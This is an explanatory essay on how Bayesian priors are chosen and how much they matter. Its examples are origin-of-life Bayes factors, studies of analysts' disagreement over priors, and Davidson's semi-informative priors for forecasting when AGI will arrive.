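### New dates for the first life

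Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats the rate at which intelligence evolves as a second unknown. He also objects to priors that need an arbitrary lower limit, so he considers the proportion of times life would begin if Earth's history ran repeatedly, and gives that proportion Jeffreys' prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2).

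His main result avoids even this choice by comparing only the two extremes, a very fast start and a very slow one. Let T be the total time during which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and let t be the longest time life could have taken to appear. Suppose that intelligence evolves slowly. If life also starts slowly, every pair of timings that fits within T is equally probable, and the chance of a pair like Earth's is 2t²/T². If life starts almost at once, only the timing of intelligence is uncertain, and the chance is t/T. Dividing the second chance by the first gives

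Bayes factor for a fast start = T / (2t)

Kipping shows that this Bayes factor is a minimum, because it would only rise if intelligence evolved faster. In 2020 he used two dates for the first life, one from microfossils and one from disputed traces of carbon. His 2025 paper, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, added two more, one from layered structures in Greenland and one from a new genetic estimate of when the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) lived.

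| Evidence | Age in billions of years | Minimum Bayes factor for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 |
| Layered structures in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Genetic date for LUCA | 4.2 | 13 |

The genetic date raised the Bayes factor from 8.7 to 13, past the conventional threshold of 10 for "strong" evidence. It stays at 10 or above even if an unknown civilisation arose on Earth 535 million years ago, and whatever date Earth stops being habitable. But the change is smaller than the new label suggests. Someone who began with even odds would move from 90% to 93%, and someone who began at 100 to 1 against a fast start would still be at about 8 to 1 against. Kipping's claim that people with very different priors would agree therefore holds for the Bayes factor, but they could still disagree about whether a fast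 start is likely.

The earliest dates are also the least secure. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, notes that geological strain makes the Greenland structures hard to interpret, and that carbon from meteorites or Earth's crust could resemble the carbon in the zircon. The date for LUCA comes from *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024), which compared genes that had duplicated before LUCA lived and used fossils and isotopes to convert the genetic differences into years. The 95% interval runs from 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, which corresponds to Bayes factors from 8 to 36.

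The estimate of LUCA's age also depends on a prior. Moody and colleagues set LUCA's maximum age at about 4.51 billion years, their date for the impact that formed the Moon and would have sterilised Earth. Westall cites a newer date for the impact, 4.36 billion years ago. If Earth became habitable only 4.34 billion years ago and LUCA's date stayed the same, the Bayes factor would rise to about 19. But a later impact would also lower the maximum age used in the genetic analysis, which could make the estimate of LUCA's age younger and reduce the Bayes factor again.

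### Is our existence evidence?

All these calculations start from the fact that someone exists to do them. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, argues that life on Earth is itself evidence that life starts easily. He compares it to a person's conception, which is more probable if the parents used no contraception, even though the person had to exist to ask the question. He estimates that, before life began, the probability of life on Earth was close to 1 if life starts easily and below 1/10 if it doesn't, which gives a Bayes factor of more than 10.

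Treating Earth as a planet chosen in advance ignores the fact that observers would have asked the same question wherever they had evolved. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) instead calculates the probability that observers exist on at least one of N habitable planets. If N is a million and each planet has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing observers, that probability is above 99.99%. Raising the chance per planet to 1 in 10 hardly changes the result. By this calculation, our existence rules out only rates so low that the universe would probably be empty.

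Brewer and colleagues also show that several rival likelihoods for the early start are compatible. They differ in whether the analyst counts our existence and the present date as data or has already included them in the prior. When comparing published results, an analyst who takes a prior from one paper and a likelihood from another could count the same fact twice or leave it out.

### What kind of data would help

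In both situations, the analyst learns almost nothing from the data about the feature of the prior that determines the conclusion. A million measurements can give a precise estimate of one effect, but the width of the prior describes how large effects of that kind tend to be, and the analyst still has only one example of them. Evidence that life on Earth began earlier lowers the probabilities of all the very low rates by the same factor, so the prior still sets their probabilities relative to one another. Forecasters who rely on a record without any successes have a similar problem.

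Data from other cases can help in ways that more data about the same case can't. Schad and colleagues base the prior for a psychological effect on a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which gives evidence about how wide the prior should be. For the origin of life, Spiegel and Turner consider the effect of finding that life had also begun independently on Mars. Assuming it had half a billion years to do so, the discovery would multiply the likelihood by 1 − exp(−0.5λ). This factor approaches zero as the rate λ falls, so the data would finally count most heavily against the lowest rates. With the logarithmic prior, the chance that λ is below 1 would drop to about 1%, whether the prior's lower limit is 10⁻³ or 10⁻²².

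## Do analysts given the same problem choose the same prior?

Changing the width of a prior can reverse the result of a test, so it matters how much competent analysts' priors differ. Few researchers have measured this. The two main studies, with 50 and 6 participants, suggest that people with similar training can choose very different priors, but that these differences often don't change the main conclusion.

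### What "art" could mean

The saying that choosing a prior is more art than science has no obvious author. The closest published wording may be the title of a 2018 book, *Elicitation: The Science and Art of Structuring Judgement*, which is cited in *Whose Judgement?*, a paper on elicitation. O'Hagan seems to respond to this description in the subtitle of *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, "Subjective but scientific". Statisticians make several claims that the saying might summarize, usually without using the word "art".

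Some argue that no rule settles the choice of prior. *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) says it is well known that Bayesian statistics requires judgement in choosing one. The statistician Keith O'Rourke, in a discussion under his blog post *The Prior*, doubts there will ever be rules for rethinking a prior after a surprising result.

Choosing a prior well also takes practice. A commenter on the blog post *What is a prior distribution?* (2012) disliked the phrase "subjective belief" because it made a trained statistician's lifetime of experience sound sloppy. O'Rourke thinks working repeatedly on similar problems helps, but says many statisticians, himself included, don't get to do that.

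*Multibridge*, a 2023 paper on software for testing hypotheses about proportions, acknowledges that the choice of prior is somewhat arbitrary even when it is based on theory. A theory may predict that a proportion rises from one group to the next, but it won't supply the exact numbers for the prior. Evans, in a book chapter on choosing and checking priors, warns that an arbitrary choice would undermine the analysis.

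Analysts could disagree under any of these claims, so why they disagree matters more than how much. If choosing a prior takes skill, experienced analysts should be able to justify their choices from what they know, and their priors should be more accurate than a beginner's. If the choice is arbitrary, priors should change with things unrelated to the unknown quantity, such as how a question is worded.

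### Fifty analysts and a balloon game

In *Prior Setting in Practice* (2020), Sarma and Kay gave 50 people the same experiment and model and asked them for priors. Almost all rated their knowledge of statistics as moderate or better, and most said the same of Bayesian statistics. Nine later explained their choices in interviews.

The experiment, which was real, tested whether holding an expansive posture (a "power pose") or a constricted one changes how much risk people take. Participants pump up a balloon on a screen and earn a point for each pump. The balloon bursts after a random number of pumps, at most 128, and the best strategy is to stop at 64. Sarma and Kay also told the respondents that the average number of pumps in 22 earlier studies had ranged from 24.6 to 44.1.

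The model has two unknowns:

log(average pumps) = α + β × condition

where the condition is 0 for the constricted posture and 1 for the expansive one. So α is the logarithm of the average number of pumps after a constricted posture, and β is the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. For each unknown, respondents chose either a normal distribution or a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and then set its centre and scale.

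Sarma and Kay judged from the written explanations that 22 respondents wanted a weakly informative prior for α. One of them chose a t distribution with centre 3.92 and scale 0.21, explaining that the balloon would burst before 100 pumps, although under the game's rules more than a fifth of balloons would last longer. Another chose a normal distribution with centre 3.52 and scale 0.89 to exclude averages above 128, which are impossible, but this prior gives them a probability of about 7%. When converted back to pumps, the 95% interval for the average runs from 26 to 98 under the first prior and from 6 to 193 under the second.

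Fifteen of the 22 did better, giving less than 5% probability to values above 128 pumps, which is a reasonable test of whether a prior rules out absurd values. But some of the 15 also put almost no probability above 80 pumps, so their priors could equally be called informative.

Respondents differed more about β, for which they had no physical limit or earlier studies to go on. Of the 26 who seemed to want a weakly informative prior, one chose the smallest scale the software allowed, 0.2, and at least five chose the largest, 1.0. The table shows what five priors like those the respondents chose imply about the game.

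| Prior on β | 95% interval for the ratio of average pumps | Chance that one posture at least doubles the pumps of the other |
|---|---|---|
| normal(0, 0.2) | 0.68 to 1.48 | 0.05% |
| t(0, 0.2) | 0.53 to 1.89 | 4% |
| normal(0, 0.5) | 0.38 to 2.66 | 17% |
| normal(0, 1) | 0.14 to 7.1 | 49% |
| t(0, 1) | 0.04 to 24 | 54% |

Suppose the experiment then finds 20% more pumps after the expansive posture, with a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale. The estimate is 16% with the normal(0, 0.2) prior and 20% with the normal(0, 1) prior, a difference few readers would care about. But in a test of whether posture has any effect, the narrower prior gives a Bayes factor of 1.7 in favour of an effect, while the wider prior gives a Bayes factor of 1.9 against one.

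### Experience, caution and mistakes

The interviews explain much of the variation. People who knew psychology, or had followed its replication problems, tended to choose narrow priors centred on zero. One had read about power poses and expected them to have little effect. Two others chose the largest scale the software allowed and said they would have gone wider if they could. One of these two usually works with uniform priors.

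Participants also used the shape of the curve to express doubt about their own judgement. One wanted a prior close to zero but picked the t distribution "because maybe I'm wrong". With a scale of 0.2, the t distribution makes a doubling or halving about 75 times as probable as the normal distribution does. Habit may also have played a part, because many of these analysts use the package brms, where the t distribution is a default for the intercept, though not for β.

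Other differences came from mistakes. One interviewee chose a normal(0, 1) prior for β while believing that a threefold effect was unlikely, but that prior gives a 27% chance of a change by a factor of three or more in either direction. The interviewee had seen that most of the bell curve lies between −2 and 2 but had not realized that, on a log scale, this range extends to a sevenfold effect. The interviewee revised the prior after seeing it expressed in terms of pumps.

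Sarma and Kay conclude that, without concrete guidelines, a weakly informative prior depends more on the analyst's "taste and experience". Taste and experience correspond to different meanings of "art". A psychologist who is sceptical about power poses is using experience relevant to β. Preferring uniform priors for every problem is closer to taste. The study can't show whether experience improved the priors, because Sarma and Kay didn't compare them with the true effect or with beginners' priors.

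Sarma and Kay recruited mainly through their own Twitter accounts, so many respondents used Stan and related software, whose developers recommend weakly informative priors. Analysts from other traditions might have disagreed more. The study's software must also have hidden some disagreement, because it allowed no flat priors and no scale for β outside the range from 0.2 to 1. On the other hand, nobody's research depended on the answers, and an analyst choosing a prior for their own paper might have caught the mistake about the log scale.

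### From a belief to a number

The participants mostly used three strategies to turn their beliefs into a centre and a scale for the prior. In centrality matching, the analyst centres the prior on a best guess. Someone who expects 50 pumps sets the centre of α to log 50, or about 3.9.

In interval matching, an analyst turns a range into a prior. An analyst who is 95% sure that the average lies between 16 and 64 pumps takes the logarithms of both limits, 2.77 and 4.16. The centre of the prior is their midpoint, 3.47. The standard deviation is the distance from the midpoint to either limit, 0.69, divided by 1.96, which gives 0.35.

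The third strategy, visual probability mass allocation, is less exact. The analyst adjusts the curve until the area above some value, such as 128 pumps, looks small enough.

Survey respondents' choice of strategy depended partly on which of three displays they saw: the prior on its own log scale, the prior converted to pumps or a ratio of pumps, or results from 20 imaginary experiments simulated from the priors. On the log scale, the prior has a familiar bell shape, which makes it easy to match a centre or an interval. With the other displays, people relied more on judging areas by eye. Seven of the nine interviewees disliked working on the log scale, and one called it "performing mental gymnastics".

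*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026), a paper on the design of elicitation tools, says that the choice of display can affect how even experienced Bayesian statisticians set a prior. Sarma and Kay's interviews support this, since at least one person changed a prior after seeing a different display. Their survey didn't show a general effect on the priors people chose, which varied about as much within each display group as between groups. But the survey divided only 50 people among three displays, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

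A commenter on O'Rourke's post suggests a reason not to worry much about such variation. The commenter offers two priors for a stranger's height, an exponential distribution and a gamma distribution, both with a mean of 170 cm. The exponential gives a 6% chance that the stranger is shorter than 10 cm, and the gamma less than 0.1%. The commenter would accept either, since a tape measurement, like a reading from the precise bathroom scale, will outweigh the prior. O'Rourke replied that it depends on the problem. Epidemiologists, for example, seldom have any data on the biases they need to correct.

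### Six psychologists and 1,710 tests

Whether such differences change conclusions depends on the data researchers collect. In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) took priors from six researchers at the University of Amsterdam, applied each one to 1,710 published results, and compared the resulting Bayes factors.

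The six experts were two social psychologists, two cognitive neuroscientists and two developmental psychologists. Each placed chips on a grid to describe the small-to-medium effects typical of their own field. Software fitted a curve to the chips, and the expert could adjust it. The experts did this once for correlations and once for Cohen's δ, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A δ of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

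The most probable value of δ ranged from 0.1 for Expert 1 to 0.6 for Expert 3. Three experts put more than 70% of their probability above 0.5, the conventional value for a medium effect. Differences between fields don't explain the widest gap, because Expert 1 and Expert 2, who was one of those three, are both social psychologists.

Some answers also seem to depend on the scale used in the question. Expert 6 expected the largest correlations, with a peak around 0.4. By the standard conversion for two equal groups, that corresponds to a δ of about 0.87, yet the expert was 95% sure that δ lay between 0.14 and 0.48. The expert may have had different kinds of study in mind for the two questions. If not, an inconsistency like this would make a prior arbitrary.

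Stefan and colleagues then re-analysed 855 t-tests from two psychology journals and 855 correlations from two journals of applied psychology, using the six priors and a standard default. They compared the results for every pair of priors.

| | Most pairs of priors | Lowest agreement, involving Expert 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factors favour the same hypothesis | Over 90% of tests | 77.5% for correlations, 87.7% for t-tests |
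| Bayes factors fall in the same category of strength, with 10 as the threshold for "strong" | Often 90% or more, but 80% or less for several pairs | 47% |

No test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another. When two Bayes factors were far apart, both were usually very large. For a correlation of 0.3 among 260 people, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is 110,157 to 1 under Expert 4's prior and 60,436 to 1 under Expert 6's, a difference that wouldn't change anyone's decision.

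Expert 1 disagreed most with the others because this expert's prior was concentrated near zero and therefore predicted almost the same data as "no effect" does. Distinguishing such similar hypotheses takes a large sample, so Expert 1's Bayes factors were often inconclusive where the other experts' were strong. That doesn't make Expert 1 wrong, because a researcher who expects tiny effects should find small studies uninformative.

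The high rates of agreement depend on which results the researchers tested. The median effect in the t-tests was 0.57, and a large effect is convincing under any of these priors. Among the correlations, where the median was only 0.15, Expert 1 agreed less often with the others. Reversals are likely to be more common than these averages suggest in fields that study small effects with small samples.

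The study's design also produced some of the agreement, because the interviewers told all six experts to assume that the effect existed, was positive and was small to medium in size. The experts therefore could not disagree about the questions that divide researchers most, as in the dispute over precognition. But they weren't describing the same effect, and a panel asked about one particular experiment might have agreed more closely. Stefan and colleagues caution against concluding that informed priors generally leave test decisions unchanged.

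### The interviewer's share of the prior

Two analysts can also get different priors from the same expert. In *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation*, Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers (2022) reviewed the decisions an analyst makes, from setting up the questions to combining the answers. They worked through examples in which the experts' answers stay fixed and only the analyst's decisions change, but didn't run an experiment on analysts.

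The surgeon's three answers about death rates are an example of this, because two different curves fitted them equally well. Another example is the two surgeons whose pooled distribution had one hump or two, depending on the formula. Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers conclude that elicitation leaves the problem of choosing a prior in place and moves the influential decisions to another level, where readers are less likely to notice them. An analyst who wanted a particular result could try several curves and pooling formulas and report only one.

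This is the best support for the claim that priors are arbitrary, since the shape of a fitted curve's tail may reflect nothing the expert knows. But it applies only to decisions the expert never sees. When the facilitator asked the surgeon to choose between the two curves, the choice again reflected the surgeon's judgement. Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers recommend documenting every decision and suggest a new kind of sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the analysis with the other priors that the same interview could have produced.

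### What analysts report

Readers can't judge a prior unless the analysts state it, defend it and show what happens under alternatives. O'Rourke has the impression that analysts check priors less than any other part of a Bayesian analysis, and that some would rather leave them to a subject expert or copy the defaults from a software manual. Stefan and colleagues say that researchers in psychology often consult a single expert, or merge several experts' opinions into one prior without showing how far they differed. According to *Choosing informative priors in Bayesian regression models*, a tutorial from June 2026, many researchers use noninformative priors because they worry about seeming subjective. These are practitioners' impressions, which are weaker evidence than a count of published papers would be.

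Recommendations for authors aim to make the choice of prior visible and to make it harder to pick a convenient one. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* asks authors to explain their mathematical model, which includes the prior. It also warns against testing null hypotheses as a ritual. If authors followed that advice, many papers would not need the calculation that is most sensitive to the prior. *Multibridge* recommends that researchers choose the main prior and a set of plausible alternatives before seeing the data, register them publicly, and report the resulting range of Bayes factors. The FDA's draft guidance is stricter than either, because it demands that the trial protocol fully specify and justify the prior.

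Thorough checking can be expensive. O'Rourke describes a project from about 25 years earlier, in which social workers, lawyers and judges spent two days working out how to predict when a court would find that a child had been neglected. They rated five kinds of care, such as food and shelter, from one (fully provided) to five (hardly provided at all). The facilitators invented cases overnight, and the experts compared their own predictions for these cases with those from their draft rule, then revised both. Under the final rule, they predicted a finding of neglect if any rating was five or at least three ratings were four. O'Rourke now regards this process as the careful testing of a prior. The project cost more than $20,000, and he never learned how well the rule worked.

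### More analysts per dataset

Both studies of disagreement supplied the model and asked only about the prior, but in ordinary research analysts choose the model too. Gelman and Hennig, in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), call it a mistake to treat the prior as the only subjective part of an analysis. They acknowledge the argument that the prior is a special case because unlimited data could determine the model for the data but not the prior. But analysts can sometimes estimate a prior from the frequencies in past data, and they make somewhat arbitrary choices throughout a statistical model. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives the example of researchers choosing between several kinds of regression, using the same mixture of knowledge and experience as when they choose a prior.

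Researchers can measure all these choices together by giving many teams the same dataset to analyse independently. In his slides for the talk *The Ockham Fraction*, Wagenmakers says that such projects can provide crucial insight but take too much organising for routine use. He and his colleagues propose a smaller version, in which a few other analysts write short re-analyses that the journal publishes alongside the original article. If those analysts chose their own priors and explained them, readers could see how much the choice mattered for that result.

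## How are priors chosen for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive?

Forecasters trying to predict when advanced AI will arrive have only a record of the event not happening, like the surgeons with ten operations and no deaths. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, is the fullest public attempt to build a prior for this question.

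Davidson wanted to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by the end of 2036. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson meant this person's probability as a starting point, which forecasters should update using other evidence.

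### Why Laplace's rule fails

The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any research had taken place, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Jeffreys' prior is little better, giving 82% within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast.

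The rule's early predictions also depend on how long a trial lasts, which should make no difference. The rule gives a 99% chance of AGI in the first ten years if trials last one month, but 83% if they last two years.

Both problems arise because Laplace's rule uses only the record. Someone who applied it to a month-old building would expect the building to last about another month. Most buildings last far longer, and an estimate for this one should take that into account.

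### Four inputs

Davidson keeps the beta distribution that underlies Laplace's rule but lets the analyst choose its shape. His version has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how fast failures lower that chance. A smaller v makes it fall faster.
- The start date determines which failures count.
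- The trial definition determines what counts as one attempt, such as a year or a given increase in research effort.

The formula follows from the beta rule. Let the prior be Beta(v, b), where b is the number of virtual failures. Its mean must equal f, so v/(v + b) = f, and therefore v + b = v/f. After n real failures the posterior is Beta(v, b + n), and the chance of success on the next trial is its mean:

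v / (v + b + n) = v / (v/f + n) = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

With one virtual success, this becomes 1/(1/f + n).

To find the chance of AGI within the next m trials, multiply the chances of failure. The next trial fails with probability (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n), the one after it with probability (1/f + n)/(1/f + n + 1), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

P(AGI within m trials) = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

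From the end of 2020, n is 64 and m is 16, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(1/f + 79). The table shows the result for four values of f. The last column repeats the calculation from the end of 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived by then.

| First-trial probability | Time from 1956 to an even chance of AGI | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
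| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 year | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson favours 1/300 as a central value for the initial annual chance of AGI. With one virtual success, that prior has an effective sample size of 300 years, so 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364. Someone who concludes from the failures since 1956 that AGI must be far off is therefore relying mostly on an opinion about how hard the problem was at the start.

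The other inputs matter less when f is this low. Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by asking which updates seem reasonable. If the annual chance starts at 1/100 and a century passes without success, it falls to 1/1,100 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/200 with one, and to 1/110 with ten. He found the first change too large and the last too small, and settled on values between a half and one. Using a half instead of one lowers the central figure from 4.2% to 3.6%.

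Moving the start to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's, raises the estimate to 4.8%. Moving it back to 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the estimate to 0.2%. That calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age as much weight as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson instead weighted each year by the pace of technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 modern years, and the estimate was 3.1%.

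### Which past cases resemble AGI?

Davidson takes the first-trial probability from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that supply a base rate for a new one.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Implied f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | A 25% chance of success within 100 years, or more optimistically 50% within 50 years | 1/300, or 1/50 |
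| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Ten candidates, with less than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history, adjusted for the pace of technological progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The share of open conjectures that mathematicians resolve each year | About 1/170 |

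The best data are on mathematical conjectures, the least relevant class. Researchers have counted how long conjectures stay open, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. For the first class, which he considers the most relevant, his evidence is a list of 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. The list includes only successes and leaves out any field that tried for a century and failed, so the median is biased downwards. He tried to allow for this in the conservative estimate.

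He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He favours values from 1/1000 to 1/100 and would find it hard to defend anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. Those outer limits imply chances of 0.5% and 12% by 2036.

This is the reference-class problem. AGI belongs to all four classes and to many others, each with its own rate of success, and no rule determines which to use. The report's reviewers suggested another class, ancient ambitions such as immortality, cheaply turning lead into gold and flying to the moon, only some of which people have achieved. The principle of indifference has a similar problem, since its answer depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. Reference classes at least draw on facts about the world, so people who disagree can argue about whether AGI is more like landing on the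 moon or proving a theorem.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the same prior should work for other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. This is a useful test, because a method that predicted a great many miraculous inventions would be wrong somewhere. Davidson's second reference class is his version of this test. He used it to rule out high values of f, though he put little trust in the exact limit. He also proposed applying the method to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its forecasts would have been well calibrated.

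### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years that researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because he didn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required.

To set f for these trials, he assumed that the calendar-year figure was right for a field growing at a typical rate. He used 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research had been growing at about 11%, so each calendar year of it counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years of failure become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. With f = 1/300, the formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, roughly double the earlier figure. The probability rises because, at this value of f, the extra future attempts raise it more than the extra past failures lower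 it.

His third definition was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. The price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion since 1956, and he expected another hundredfold fall by 2036. He also expected spending on the largest system to rise from about $4.6 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. Averaging several ways of setting the prior gave 15%.

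One of those ways didn't use the beta distribution. The analyst assumed that AGI needs at least 10²¹ operations and probably no more than 10⁴¹. The lower figure is enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers fix the bugs, and the upper one is a rough estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution. Reserving a 20% probability for larger amounts left 4% for each of the 20 tenfold steps in between. By 2020, developers had passed 2.7 of those steps without building AGI. On the lower spending forecast they would take another 3.3 by 2036, so the chance of AGI by then is 3.3 × 4% divided by the remaining 89%, or 15%.

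Under this prior, each failure raises the chance of success on the next step, whereas under the beta rule each failure lowers it. The chance starts at 4% and rises to 6.7% after ten failures, because fewer steps are left. An analyst who believes there is an upper limit on the effort required should therefore become more hopeful about the next step after each failure, and one with no such limit in mind should become less so.

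Davidson gave each of the three trial definitions an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then updated these weights to reflect that AGI had not arrived by 2020. In a simpler example, an analyst gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. Under these priors, the probability of 64 years without AGI is 12%, 61% and 94% respectively, so the updated weights are 7%, 36% and 56%. The most optimistic prior loses most of its weight, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4%.

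The final estimate was about an 8% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Lowering several inputs together gave 1%, and raising them together gave 18%. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition, and he published a tool where readers could enter their own.

### What the critics objected to

The rule makes AGI more likely in the first year of research than in any later one, which is implausible if the work requires many steps. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century at about 25%. Requiring two tasks raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The chance rises because the extra tasks shift probability from the early decades to later ones.

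That reply works only for someone who doesn't know how many tasks remain. Suppose an analyst knew in 2020 that researchers still had three to complete, and used Laplace's rule to give each a 20% chance of being completed by 2036. The chance of completing all three by then would be 0.8%. Knowing what AI can already do would therefore affect the forecast more than most of the four inputs, but the person in isolation doesn't have that knowledge.

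A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the report, objected that there is no clear-cut first trial and concluded that the prior was not even semi-informative but "useless". The premise is fair, since nothing in 1956 corresponds to drawing one ball from an urn. But choosing a first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success amounts to saying that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years, which people can debate without mentioning trials. Davidson defends the prior similarly, arguing that his results depend on the inputs and that a different family of curves would change them by less than a factor of two.

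The economist Robin Hanson, one of the academics who reviewed the report, began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that make readers search the text for scattered key assumptions. Another reviewer disliked the use of a single probability because a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, although people may want to act differently in the two cases. This reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted distributions and choose the action that limits regret, and also doubted that anyone could list all the relevant possibilities, such as a government hostile to AI research or a military attack on a country close to a breakthrough.

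Davidson illustrated the difference with an example in which investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted distributions, one implies that AGI is near and four that it is far. The expected value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But an investor's largest possible regret is 1 and a non-investor's is 2, so someone who wants to limit the worst regret does invest. Two people could therefore accept all the probabilities in the report and still act differently.

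### Every year counts as a failure

With f = 1/300, the simple forecast's chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6% in the six years since 2020 (last column of the first table). It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress, because the only evidence the rule uses is whether AGI has arrived. Davidson listed this among the weaknesses of his method. He also calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI.

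A rule that records only success or failure cannot record a near success. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that the best AI systems already amounted to AGI. The run of failures is over under that definition, but a slightly stricter one would make the same year a complete failure. Davidson had warned that his judgements about reference classes would probably not respond to small changes in the definition of AGI, which hardly mattered while AI was far from meeting any definition.

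Davidson did not intend his low figure as a final forecast, so later forecasts of an earlier arrival don't refute it. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) summarizes his results as giving a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a forecast that implies about a 76% chance by January 2037. He was forecasting the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Davidson's definition of AGI.

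By Bayes' theorem, moving from 4.6% to 76% requires a Bayes factor of about 66. That is strong evidence, but someone who has watched AI systems improve for several years might think it justified. The prior still matters. If two people apply this factor to the calendar-year rule at the end of 2025, the one who chose f = 1/100 reaches 81% and the one who chose f = 1/1000 reaches 40%.

### Priors in models of progress

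Recent forecasters mostly skip this two-stage calculation and model progress directly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. It uses this trend to estimate when AI could do all the coding at an AI company, and then how much automating research would speed up further progress. The AI Futures Project puts distributions on the uncertain inputs and simulates many futures.

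In this approach, forecasters update on each year's progress instead of counting each year without AGI as a failure. A year in which AI systems learn to complete much longer tasks moves the forecast date closer or confirms it, and a year of stagnation moves it later. The data show only the trend, so the forecaster must also decide how far it must go before AI can automate research. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one working day. The table shows how long it would take to reach three possible thresholds for automating research if the trend continued at a constant pace.

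| Length of task required | If task length doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2 years | 4 years |
| One working year | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100 working years | 7 years | 15 years |

Measurements of current systems can narrow the choice between the columns, but they help much less with the rows, because nobody has yet seen an AI system cross the threshold. The probabilities on the rows are therefore a prior, much like Davidson's f, and forecasters set them by judgement. They must also judge whether the trend will speed up, slow down or stop.

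These priors affect the tails of the forecasts. The AI Futures Project has published Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans, as 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's as 2028 to 2165. A trend measured over a few years is weak evidence about the late 22nd century, so the upper limits must depend on what the two forecasters think would happen if current methods stalled. For that case, a reference class may be their only guide.

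### How wide should the distribution be?

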